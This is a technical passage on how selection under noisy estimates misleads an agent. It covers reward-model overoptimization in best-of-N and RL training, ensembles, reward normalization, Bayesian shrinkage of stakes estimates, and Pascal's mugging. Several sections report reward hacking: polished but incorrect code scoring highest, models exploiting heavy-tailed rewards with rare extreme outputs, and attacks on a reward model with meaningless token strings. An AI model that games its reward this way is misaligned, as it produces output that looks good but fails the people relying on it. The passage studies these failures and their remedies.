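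Errors in stakes that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale belong in the Gaussian row. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are independent, Gaussian and equal in size, increasing N never lowers the average true reward, whatever the distribution of true rewards. An agent whose stakes estimates all have the same amount of this noise can therefore consider more hypotheses of the same kind without making its choice worse on average on the logarithmic scale, although its disappointment will grow. Even with heavy-tailed errors, an agent with only three hypotheses may be well below the number at which adding more starts to make its choice worse.

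### When the worst options are the noisiest

These guarantees disappear if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Gui and colleagues showed that if the errors are Gaussian but their standard deviation $\sigma(r)$ varies with the true reward $r$, best-of-N converges on whichever reward level has the largest $\sigma$. At a very high score $s$, the log-probability of the required error is

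$$-\frac{(s-r)^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} \approx -\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} + \frac{s\,r}{\sigma(r)^2}$$

The first term grows with the square of the score and depends only on the noise. The true reward first appears in the second term, which grows more slowly. If the noisiest answers are also worse than average, strong enough selection gives worse results than choosing at random.

The simulations covered both situations. The main set crossed three distributions of true reward with nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and true reward, giving 162 cells, each with 20,000 simulated sets of 512 candidates. True reward peaked and then clearly fell in 69 cells. This happened most often when true rewards were 0 or 1 (28 of 54 cells), followed by when they were spread evenly over a range (24 of 54) and when they were normally distributed and so had no upper limit (17 of 54).

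In the evenly spread case, every decline occurred when the errors were t-distributed with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. A better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the subsequent loss from 0.495 to 0.296.

Another 12 cells used Gaussian errors that were about seven times as large at one end of the reward range as at the other. True rewards ran from −1.73 to 1.73, and a random choice averaged 0. When the best candidates were the noisiest, selection was still helping at N = 512 in all six cells. When the worst were the noisiest, true reward peaked between N = 4 and N = 32 and then declined in four of the six cells. The largest drop was 1.939, and since no peak can exceed 1.73, selection in that cell ended up worse than a random choice. In another cell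 that declined, the rank accuracy (the share of pairs that the scores order correctly) was 0.828.

In the running example, if all true stakes are 10, C has the lowest product of probability and stakes and also the largest error. Suppose an agent considers equal numbers of hypotheses like A, with a true product of 6 and an error of 0.3 decades, and hypotheses like C, with a true product of 0.5 and an error of 2 decades. Choosing at random gives an average true product of 3.25. Choosing the highest estimate gives an average of 4.4 when there is one hypothesis of each kind. With ten of each, a hypothesis like C has the highest estimate about 91% of the time, and the average falls to about 1.0. The agent then does worse than chance even though each error is normal, not heavy-tailed, on the logarithmic scale.

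### Failures in real reward models

To see how often this happens in practice, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of answers from four language models to five sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and instruction-following. The collection contains 32 answers per prompt and records which are correct. They scored the answers with 13 learned reward models, which gave 65 pairings of task set and reward model.

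In six pairings, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer to the same prompt. One reward model, Eurus-7B, helped at N = 2, but correctness had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others lowered correctness from the start, and using them to choose among 32 programs was 8 to 17 points worse than picking one at random.

The incorrect programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse and to include documentation. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were better than average when Llama 3 8B had written them and worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku had.

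In the real data, ordinary accuracy checks mostly caught these problems, although the simulated model with a rank accuracy of 0.828 might suggest otherwise. Four of the six failing reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not. Gui and colleagues compared correctness among the top scores with rank accuracy as predictors of where a lower N would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first reached 0.983 and the second 0.972, a difference that was not statistically significant. Limiting N where the check on top scores found a problem raised correctness by about 9 points in the six failing pairings, but by less than 1 point across all 65.

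A separate study of mathematics problems, with up to 256 answers each, also found that failures were rare. Only one of 16 combinations of task, reward model and input format showed a clear decline. In that case, the reward model scored answers without seeing the questions. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced each question with a placeholder, so the missing questions cannot fully explain it.

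These checks require a result that can be verified, such as whether a program passes its tests, and nobody can look up C's true stakes. An agent could check some inputs to a stakes estimate this way, such as how accurately it has forecast populations, but not its judgement of how much one kind of value matters relative to another. The low failure rate among reward models is therefore weak evidence about stakes estimates, which people make with much less feedback.

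All the failures above involve scores that are too high. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied scores that are too high and too low in policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that shifts probability toward outputs with above-average reward. They showed that an output whose reward is mistakenly below the initial average generally doesn't gain probability, so the error is usually harmless unless that output was the best one. Underestimating C's stakes is likewise harmless unless C is the best hypothesis to serve. Shang and colleagues also found that some errors help, because a low score for a mediocre output can keep training from getting stuck on it. This benefit comes from gradual learning, so an agent that just picks the largest product would not get it.

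### Measuring tails and limiting their effect

Before these experiments, Kwa and colleagues tested in 2024 whether reward models have heavy tails, because the outcome of strong selection depends on this in their theorem. They examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored random strings of text and 16,000 passages written by a chat model, and compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

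Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. The strings it found had only modest scores, and the chat model would almost never write them. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03.

These tests measured the reward models' scores, whereas the theorem is about their errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, but they doubt that the errors are independent of true value. If the errors were light-tailed and independent, stronger optimization should keep helping, yet Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true reward eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value are dependent, and the simulations with unequal noise show one way this could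 happen. Gui and colleagues' results also suggest that the shape of the score distribution is a poor guide. The spread of the top scores did worse than chance (0.355) at predicting where a lower N would help.

Evidence from 2026 supports the view that ordinary reward optimization resembles selection with light tails. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, compare it to choosing among normally distributed options on the basis of noisy comparisons. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of possible answers relevant to a prompt, and $K$ a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the expected gain is at most

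$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. With no comparisons, the limit is zero, however hard the agent optimizes. Similarly, an agent with no evidence about relative stakes learns nothing more about which hypothesis matters more by searching harder through the same guesses.

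Developers usually limit $K$ with a penalty on KL divergence, an average measure of how much a model's output probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing extremely high-scoring outputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Rényi divergence instead, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of individual outputs. The paper assumes that the chance of a reward larger than $t$ falls at least as fast as $2e^{-(t/k)^\theta}$ for some scale $k$. A $\theta$ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, and a $\theta$ below 1 allows heavy ones. The largest of $n$ rewards then grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 10 outputs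 to 1,000 triples $\log n$, so the largest reward can grow about 1.7-fold if $\theta$ is 2 and ninefold if it is 0.5.

Their main bound for training says that the average reward can rise by at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_\alpha + c]^{1/\theta} + 2\right)$$

where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, $C$ measures the scale of the rewards, and $c$ is a constant that depends on $\theta$ and the type of Rényi divergence. This limits how far the measured reward can be inflated. It does not guarantee that the outputs are any good.

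Since open reward models usually look light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They scored the results with a larger reward model not used in training. With the KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing, whereas with the Rényi penalty they rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared without the artificial powers when a model learned to attack a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to text optimized to get them.

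The bounds don't cover errors like those in C's stakes, which are lognormal in ordinary units, because a lognormal tail eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-(t/k)^\theta}$ for every positive $\theta$. The bounds would apply to the logarithm of the stakes, but the mixture uses the stakes themselves.

### Averaging several reward models

Experiments with ensembles, where several reward models score the same outputs, come closest to a mixture. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and in some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the preferences. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers using the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

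All three rules nearly always beat a single reward model, with gains of about 30% on accurate labels and up to about 75% on noisy ones. With noisy labels, true reward eventually declined under the mean but not under the other two rules. Coste and colleagues explain that a single member that overestimates an answer can raise the mean, whereas the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate it. The final difference was small, however, with the mean's answers beating those of single reward models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum.

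Coste and colleagues don't describe putting the five models on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that a common scale matters for some rules for combining scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. These constants don't change which answer has the highest mean, but they can determine which model supplies the minimum or the median. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this variation by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. The models already shared a unit because the training formula converts a given difference in score into the same odds of preference in every model, but value hypotheses have no such formula.

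Even with this correction, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean with a penalty, so the two studies disagree about the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles work better when their members differ more. Ensembles whose members had separate initial training on general text did better than those whose members differed only in their later training on preferences. But no ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. For example, summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

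Members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity. The equivalent for stakes is therefore to make several estimates of C's stakes, and the choice of how to combine them matters more than it did for reward models. Suppose the agent has five independent estimates, each with an error of 2 decades, and knows that A's product is 6:

| How the agent combines its estimates of C's stakes | Chance of serving C if its true stakes are 10 | Chance of serving C if its true stakes are 10,000 |
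|---|---|---|
| Uses one estimate | 29% | 83% |
| Averages the five logarithms | 11% | 98% |
| Averages the five raw figures | At least 64% | Over 99% |
| Takes the minimum | 0.2% | 40% |

When C's true stakes are low, averaging the raw figures is worse than using one estimate, because one large overestimate can raise the average above the threshold. Taking the minimum prevents that mistake but usually misses C when its stakes really are 10,000. Averaging the logarithms improves both columns, but only if the estimates are independent. If all five depend on the same guess about the size of the future, their shared error remains, as it did in the ensembles.

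### Combining rewards for different things

Developers also train models on several rewards that measure different qualities, which is closer to combining different values. They have repeatedly found that the reward with the largest numbers dominates the others. In *LightningRL* (2026), a correctness reward of −1 or 1 often outweighed a finer-grained reward for speed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that in image generation, the reward with the highest variance dominates a weighted sum. C's estimate of 10,000 likewise dominates a sum with estimates of 10 and 15.

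The usual remedy is to standardize each reward before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) introduced a widely used version that normalizes each reward separately within a group of outputs. This consistently outperformed normalizing the sum. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the formula as $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the current batch. *DARC* (2026) applies a similar step to several reward models that score the same answers.

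Normalization works here because the original scales are mostly accidental, and developers can choose weights that reflect what they care about. Normalizing value hypotheses would discard the information about their stakes, so the agent would serve A, the most probable one.

Rewards on the same scale can still have unequal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when normalized rewards are correlated, adding them counts their shared variation once for each reward that contains it. Its correction raised reward during training in some settings, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower than with GDPO. An agent with a mixture of value hypotheses can avoid the equivalent mistake by dividing a view's probability among its near-duplicates instead of giving each the full amount.

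Another approach limits how much any one reward can contribute. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference level from each reward and applies the function $\log(1/(1+e^{-r}))$ before adding them. This function is −0.69 at the reference level and never rises above 0. Compared with a reward at the reference level, a very high reward therefore raises the sum by at most 0.69, while a reward 10 below that level lowers it by more than 9. The sum thus favours outputs that are good in every respect, and in experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness it substantially outperformed adding the untransformed rewards. A similar limit on C's contribution would stop a large overestimate from dominating the mixture, but it would limit C equally when the estimate was correct.

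## Shrinking stakes estimates toward a prior

Unlike a cap on C's contribution, shrinkage adjusts an estimate more the noisier it is, so an accurate estimate of 10,000 changes less than a noisy one. Bayes' rule combines the estimate with a prior over the true stakes, and the mean of the resulting posterior distribution replaces the raw estimate in the mixture. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes advice to combine the prior and the estimate "using Bayes' rule before choosing an alternative". Correcting the estimates before choosing means the correction can change the choice as well as the forecast.

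### Why posterior means do not disappoint

Smith and Winkler's second proposition is that ranking options by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. Let $\hat\mu$ be the set of estimates and $\bar\mu_i = E[\mu_i \mid \hat\mu]$ the posterior mean of option $i$. If option $k$ has the highest posterior mean, then $E[\mu_k - \bar\mu_k] = 0$.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this by iterated expectation, which means averaging first with the estimates held fixed and then over the estimates:

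$$E[\mu_k - \bar\mu_k] = E\big[\,E[\mu_k \mid \hat\mu] - \bar\mu_k\,\big] = E[\bar\mu_k - \bar\mu_k] = 0$$

The estimates determine the posterior means and therefore $k$. Given the estimates, the average true value of option $k$ is, by definition, its posterior mean.

The same step shows that the choice itself is at least as good. Let $j$ be the option that some other rule picks from the same estimates. Then

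$$E[\mu_k] - E[\mu_j] = E[\bar\mu_k - \bar\mu_j] \ge 0$$

because no option has a higher posterior mean than $k$. *Valuing Winners* argues that the best correction for selection generally depends on whether the decision maker wants accurate values or low regret, which is called loss here. *Valuing Winners* (2026) is concerned with experiments in which the right correction is not obvious. If the prior is correct, posterior means achieve both aims on average.

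Both results also hold for the mixture. Because the mixture is linear in the stakes, the agent needs only the posterior mean $\bar s_i$ of each hypothesis's stakes. Assuming the probabilities $p_i$ are right, the expected value of action $a$ is $\sum_i p_i \bar s_i v_i(a)$.

Selecting among posterior means doesn't bring back the optimizer's curse, though a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since the adjusted values are also estimates. The posterior means already account for everything that can be learned from the original estimates about their errors, and selecting among them adds no new information. This holds only if each posterior mean uses all the estimates. Another commenter pointed out that someone who adjusts each estimate separately, and ignores information the estimates share, will still be disappointed.

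The guarantee that posterior means don't disappoint on average assumes that the true values come from the prior. This is why it can hold under a very wide prior, even though the posterior means are then almost identical to the raw estimates. When true values vary that widely, the best option usually stands out, so the raw estimates disappoint little too. Take three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If their true values are equal, the highest estimate exceeds its option's true value by 0.85 on average. The average excess falls to 0.60 if the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.08 if they vary with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that assumes a wide prior when the true values are close together will therefore still suffer most of the curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) likewise reports simulations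 in which shrinkage did best under the correct prior and got worse as the assumed prior mean moved away from the truth.

A decision maker can also remove disappointment without a prior by getting two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, then choosing with the first set and forecasting with the second. The second estimate of the winner is still right on average because it wasn't used to select it. But this corrects only the forecast, not the choice. In the running example, with all true stakes at 10, an agent that chose this way would still serve C 28% of the time.

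### The normal case

Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

$$\bar\mu = B\hat\mu + (1-B)\,m, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The shrinkage weight $B$ (unrelated to hypothesis B) is the share of the estimate that the agent keeps. With three options, a prior mean of 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20. The agent keeps half of it, which gives an average of 0.60 and matches the average true value of the chosen option.

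If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, $B$ is the same for all of them and shrinkage doesn't change their ranking. It can reverse the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell gave an example in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, but ranking by raw estimates puts the first restaurant ahead.

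The website BeerAdvocate deals with this by scoring each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. The rule is a form of shrinkage in which the average of a beer's $n$ reviews gets a weight of $B = n/(n+10)$. Averaging $n$ reviews divides the error variance by $n$, so this weight is correct if one review's error variance is ten times the variance in quality between beers.

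### Why wilder claims can count for less

GiveWell was criticizing donors who multiply together several rough guesses and act on the product. These donors often allow for error with a flat discount, which stays the same however rough the estimate is and however far it is from anything seen before. They reason that a charity is still an excellent choice even if it wastes 75% of its money.

To see how much this matters, suppose the value of an action has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 1 is an ordinary good result. Someone claims that a particular action is worth $X$, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or $2X$. If the error therefore has a standard deviation of $X$, the shrinkage weight is $1/(1+X^2)$ and the claim is worth

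$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

| Claimed value X | Value after shrinkage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.010 |

Beyond $X = 1$, the shrunken estimate falls as the claimed value $X$ grows. GiveWell applied this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if refused. The usual argument for paying is that even if the threat is 99.99% certain to be empty, the expected harm is still $0.0001X$, which becomes enormous as $X$ grows. The shrunken estimate is smaller than $0.0001X$ once $X$ passes about 100. When $X$ is a million, it is about one millionth, compared with 100 under the usual argument.

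The decline comes from assuming that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error's standard deviation were 1 for every claim, the agent would keep half of each claim, and larger claims would always count for more. The model also treats errors as additive, whereas stakes estimates tend to be off by a multiplicative factor. The GiveWell post mentions that the analysis also works on logarithms but does not carry it out.

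### Errors that multiply

Let $L = \log_{10} s$ be the logarithm of the true stakes. Suppose the prior for $L$ is normal with a standard deviation of $\tau$ decades, and write $m$ for the prior median of the stakes. As before, the error in $\log_{10}\hat s$ is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ decades. The normal formula then applies to the logarithms. After seeing the estimate, the agent's distribution for $L$ has

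$$\text{mean } (1-B)\log_{10} m + B\log_{10}\hat s, \qquad \text{variance } (1-B)\,\tau^2$$

The mixture needs the mean stakes, which are $10^{(\ln 10/2)\,\times\,\text{variance}}$ times the median, so

$$\log_{10}\bar s = (1-B)\left[\log_{10} m + \frac{\ln 10}{2}\tau^2\right] + B\log_{10}\hat s$$

The quantity in square brackets is the logarithm of $M$, the prior mean of the stakes in ordinary units. The result is therefore

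$$\bar s = M^{\,1-B}\;\hat s^{\,B}$$

Shrinkage moves an estimate toward the prior mean $M$, which can be far above the prior median. With a median of 10 and a prior spread of 1 decade, $M$ is 142. An estimate of 50 with an error of 2 decades then moves up to 115, even though it is already five times the prior median. The estimate is so noisy that the true stakes could still be in the thousands, and that possibility raises the average by more than the equally likely possibility of very low stakes reduces it.

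Shrinkage can therefore raise a noisy estimate as well as lower it. With this prior and an error of 2 decades, about 70% of the estimates the agent might receive would move up. The other 30% would move down, and by much more. They include the estimates most likely to make one hypothesis outweigh the others.

The formula changes if the errors are unbiased in ordinary units. With an error of 2 decades, the typical estimate is then too low by a factor of about 40,000, the gap between the mean and the median. The agent has to undo this before shrinking, and the result simplifies to

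$$\bar s = \left(\frac{M^2}{m}\right)^{1-B}\hat s^{\,B}$$

The pivot rises from $M$ to $M^2/m$, or from 142 to about 2,000 in the case above. An estimate of 10,000 from such a procedure is stronger evidence of high stakes than the same figure from one centred on the logarithmic scale, because such a procedure usually gives figures that are much too low. The agent gains nothing by converting one kind of estimate into the other. If it scales its figure of 10,000 down to 0.25 to make the procedure unbiased and then uses the second formula, it gets the same answer as the first formula gives for the original figure. It goes wrong only if it uses the formula for one kind of estimate on the other.

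### The three hypotheses after shrinkage

In the running example, the agent knows the stakes of A and B to within 0.3 orders of magnitude and those of C to within 2 orders of magnitude, with errors centred on zero on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the prior median is 10 for all three. The table shows the shrunken products for two values of the prior spread, along with the shrinkage weight as a percentage.

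| Hypothesis | Raw $p\hat s$ | Share kept, spread 0.5 | $p\bar s$, spread 0.5 | Share kept, spread 1 | $p\bar s$, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 74% | 7.15 | 92% | 7.5 |
| B | 5.25 | 74% | 5.62 | 92% | 6.3 |
| C | 500 | 6% | 1.40 | 20% | 16.6 |

If true stakes usually lie within a factor of about 3 of the median (0.5 decades), the agent cuts its estimate of C's stakes from 10,000 to 28 and serves A. If they usually lie within a factor of 10 (1 decade), it cuts the estimate only to 332 and still serves C. The agent switches from A to C at a prior spread of about 0.85 decades, or a factor of 7. The whole budget therefore depends on whether the stakes of value hypotheses typically vary by a factor of 3 or a factor of 10, which an agent would find hard to judge.

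The two priors differ even more in how high C's estimate must be for C to overtake A. It must be above about 185 with the wider prior and above $10^{16}$ with the narrower one.

C's lead under the wider prior comes mostly from uncertainty about its stakes. The agent's median for those stakes is only 40, and using the median would give C a product of 2.0, behind both A and B. The agent thinks there is only about a 30% chance that serving C would achieve more than serving A, but it serves C anyway because serving C would achieve so much more in those cases.

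Suppose, to isolate the effect on choices, that the agent has only A and C to choose from and knows that A's stakes are exactly 10. C's true stakes vary as the prior describes. The average true product of the chosen hypothesis is then:

| Prior spread | Always serves A | Uses the raw estimate | Uses the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 decades | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 decade | 6.0 | 9.13 | 9.15 |

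With the narrower prior, an agent that uses raw estimates does worse than if it had ignored C, and shrinkage recovers the whole loss. With the wider prior, shrinkage hardly improves the agent's choice, but it changes the forecast greatly. An agent that uses raw estimates there expects about 285,000 on average and gets 9.

A correct prior can't protect the agent in every case. Under the wider prior, if C's true stakes are 10 and the estimates for A and B are as in the table, C still wins about 26% of the time, compared with 29% for raw estimates. The guarantee applies to the average over all the stakes C might have, and under this prior the gains from the occasional very high stakes offset the losses from these mistakes.

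If returns are logarithmic, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the products, and the prior's spread affects the split less abruptly. C's share falls from 98% with raw estimates to 55% with the wider prior and 10% with the narrower one.

Shrinkage also gives the agent a reason to investigate. GiveWell complained that ranking by raw estimates doesn't penalize ignorance or reward careful work, since a guess of 10,000 counts as much as a measurement of 10,000. Suppose the agent studies C until its error is 0.3 decades and the estimate is still 10,000. C's product is then about 96 with the narrower prior and 350 with the wider one, so the agent serves C with either prior. If the study instead lowers the estimate to 10, C's product is less than 1 and the agent serves A.

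### Learning the prior from the estimates

Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian remedy, then asks where the decision maker would get the distributions it requires. BeerAdvocate can shrink toward the average over all its beers, but the number of extra reviews it adds to each beer was a judgement call. GiveWell reports that the rankings changed dramatically when the site reduced that number. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the estimates themselves.

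The simplest version relies on the fact that the variance of the estimates is the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Suppose the agent estimates the stakes of 30 hypotheses, each with an error of 0.3 decades, and the logarithms of the estimates have a variance of 0.34. Errors account for 0.09 of this, which leaves a prior variance of 0.25, or a spread of 0.5 decades. If the variance of the estimates had been 1.09, the prior's spread would have been 1 decade. These are the two priors in the running example, so in principle the agent can tell from the variance of its estimates which one to use.

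In practice, inferring the prior's spread from the estimates takes many hypotheses. If the true spread is 1 decade, the spread inferred from five estimates would fall below the switching point of 0.85 about 44% of the time, and with 30 estimates it would still do so about 17% of the time. The agent also needs to know the size of its errors. If it thinks they are 0.3 decades when they are 0.5, it will mistake some noise for real variation, make its prior too wide and shrink too little.

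*SAGE* (2026) applies the method to a system that repeatedly rewrites a language model's prompt and keeps the changes that seem to help. Chaining the measured gains together gave a total improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The average effect across changes was 1.02%, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, and the average standard error was 3.05%. For a change with that standard error, the shrinkage weight is

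$$\frac{1.88^2}{1.88^2 + 3.05^2} \approx 0.28$$

A measured gain of 6% then shrinks to about 2.4%. Most of the apparent difference between changes was noise.

The statistical case for borrowing strength in this way goes back to the 1950s, when Charles Stein discovered that estimating three or more quantities separately is never the best way to minimize their total squared error. Willard James and Stein later gave a simple formula that does better whatever the true values are. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the estimates, measured from some fixed guess, and each has error variance $\sigma^2$, the formula multiplies every one of them by

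$$1 - \frac{(k-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The fraction is an estimate of $1-B$, so the James–Stein formula is shrinkage with a weight learned from the data. For example, take five stakes estimates of 16, 4, 32, 13 and 2.5, each with an error of 0.3 decades, and a guess of 10. Their logarithms differ from that of the guess by 0.2, −0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6. The squares sum to 0.82, and the multiplier is $1 - 3(0.09)/0.82 \approx 0.67$. The estimate of 32 moves down to about 22, and the estimate of 2.5 moves up to about 4. (These are medians, and the expected stakes are about 17% higher.)

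This guarantee needs no prior, but it covers only the total error across all the hypotheses, so the estimate for an unusual one like C can get worse. The basic formula also assumes that the estimates are equally noisy, so it shrinks them all by the same proportion and never changes which logarithm is largest. To demote C relative to A, the agent has to account for the greater noise in C's estimate.

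With enough estimates, the agent doesn't even have to assume that the prior is normal. Geneticists face the optimizer's curse when they pick out the DNA variants that seem most strongly associated with a disease. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a correction based on Tweedie's formula. If each estimate $z$ has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and $p(z)$ is the density of all the estimates, then

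$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

The right-hand side doesn't include the true effects. Where the density is falling steeply, there are many more estimates just below $z$ than just above it, so an estimate of $z$ is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller effect than an underestimate of a larger one. The formula therefore moves it down. When the effects and errors are both normally distributed, this reduces to multiplying by $B$. But the agent has to measure the slope of the density, which is feasible with the huge number of variants in a genetic study and hopeless with three hypotheses, especially as far out as C's estimate.

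Smith and Winkler compromise by using a hierarchical model, in which the prior's mean is uncertain. The estimates then shrink toward a weighted average of the decision maker's initial guess and the mean of all the estimates. The weight shifts from the guess to the mean as the number of estimates grows. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues independently used the same kind of model in a 2007 paper on decision trees.

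All these methods treat the hypotheses as comparable draws from one population, which A and C may not be. Standard empirical Bayes assumes that an estimate's precision is unrelated to the true value, and *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) warns that it can perform poorly when this is false. This assumption could easily be false for stakes, because the stakes of a hypothesis that counts everyone who will ever live are hard to estimate for the same reason that they may be enormous. If speculative hypotheses have a prior median of 100 instead of 10, then even with the narrower spread of 0.5 decades, C's product is about 12 and C beats A. The paper lets the centre and spread of the prior depend on the estimate's precision, while keeping the prior's shape the same. To do this for stakes, the agent would need to estimate the stakes of some speculative hypotheses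 well enough to see how they vary, but speculative hypotheses are by definition those whose stakes it can't estimate well.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

The same correction applies to tiny probabilities, which can also be wrong by large factors. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) explores this in a dialogue continuing a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pascal has given his wallet to a stranger who promised him $10^{18}$ days of happy life. He gave the stranger a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest, so he expected 100 days in return for a wallet worth one day to him. His friend Arnauld points out that such small probabilities are hard to judge, and they work out a plan for the next mugger that allows for Pascal's mistakes.

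They begin with a case where Pascal cannot judge muggers at all. Half of muggers have a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest and half have a $10^{-20}$ chance. Pascal guesses between the two figures at random, so the true chance averages about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ whichever he guesses. Suppose the mugger always offers enough days to make the expected return 1.5 days by Pascal's estimate. If Pascal guesses the high figure, the offer's true expected value is about 0.75 days, and he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses the low figure, the mugger has to offer 10,000 times as many days, and the true expected value is about 7,500 days.

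Pascal is dismayed to find that he should trust the muggers who seem least trustworthy. Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Pascal replies that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees, but says that Pascal's actual judgements carry some information, and that Pascal could also misjudge how much to rely on them.

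In their next, more realistic model, Pascal's errors are normally distributed in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is practically the same as $\log_{10} p$ when $p$ is tiny. His estimates are then too high on average, as stakes estimates are when their errors are centred on the logarithmic scale. For example, if the true probability is $10^{-15}$, estimates of $10^{-16}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-14}$ average $3.7 \times 10^{-15}$.

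Russell gives the true log odds a prior mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, and gives Pascal's errors a standard deviation of 3. This is the lognormal model again, with probabilities in place of stakes. $B$ is 4/13, the prior median is $10^{-16}$, and the prior mean $M$ is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. The adjustments that the paper prints don't match this model:

| Pascal's estimate | Adjustment printed in the paper | Adjustment from the formula |
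|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | Divide by about 5,000 | Divide by 9.2 |
| $10^{-12}$ | Divide by 225 | Multiply by 2.6 |
| $10^{-20}$ | Multiply by about 1,500 | Multiply by about 900,000 |

Arnauld concludes that if Pascal's estimate is $10^{-12}$, he should refuse an offer that seems to return a hundredfold. But with the correct adjustment, the offer is worth 260 times the wallet, so he should accept it. Pascal should lower only estimates above $4 \times 10^{-12}$, which are about the top tenth of those he might make, and raise the rest.

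The qualitative conclusions still hold, but the plan protects Pascal much less than the dialogue suggests. As with C under the wider prior, correcting for his typical error and correcting for his average error would move his estimate in opposite directions. When his estimate is $10^{-12}$, the median of the true probability is almost 600 times lower, but the mean is 2.6 times higher because there is a small chance that the true probability is far above the estimate.

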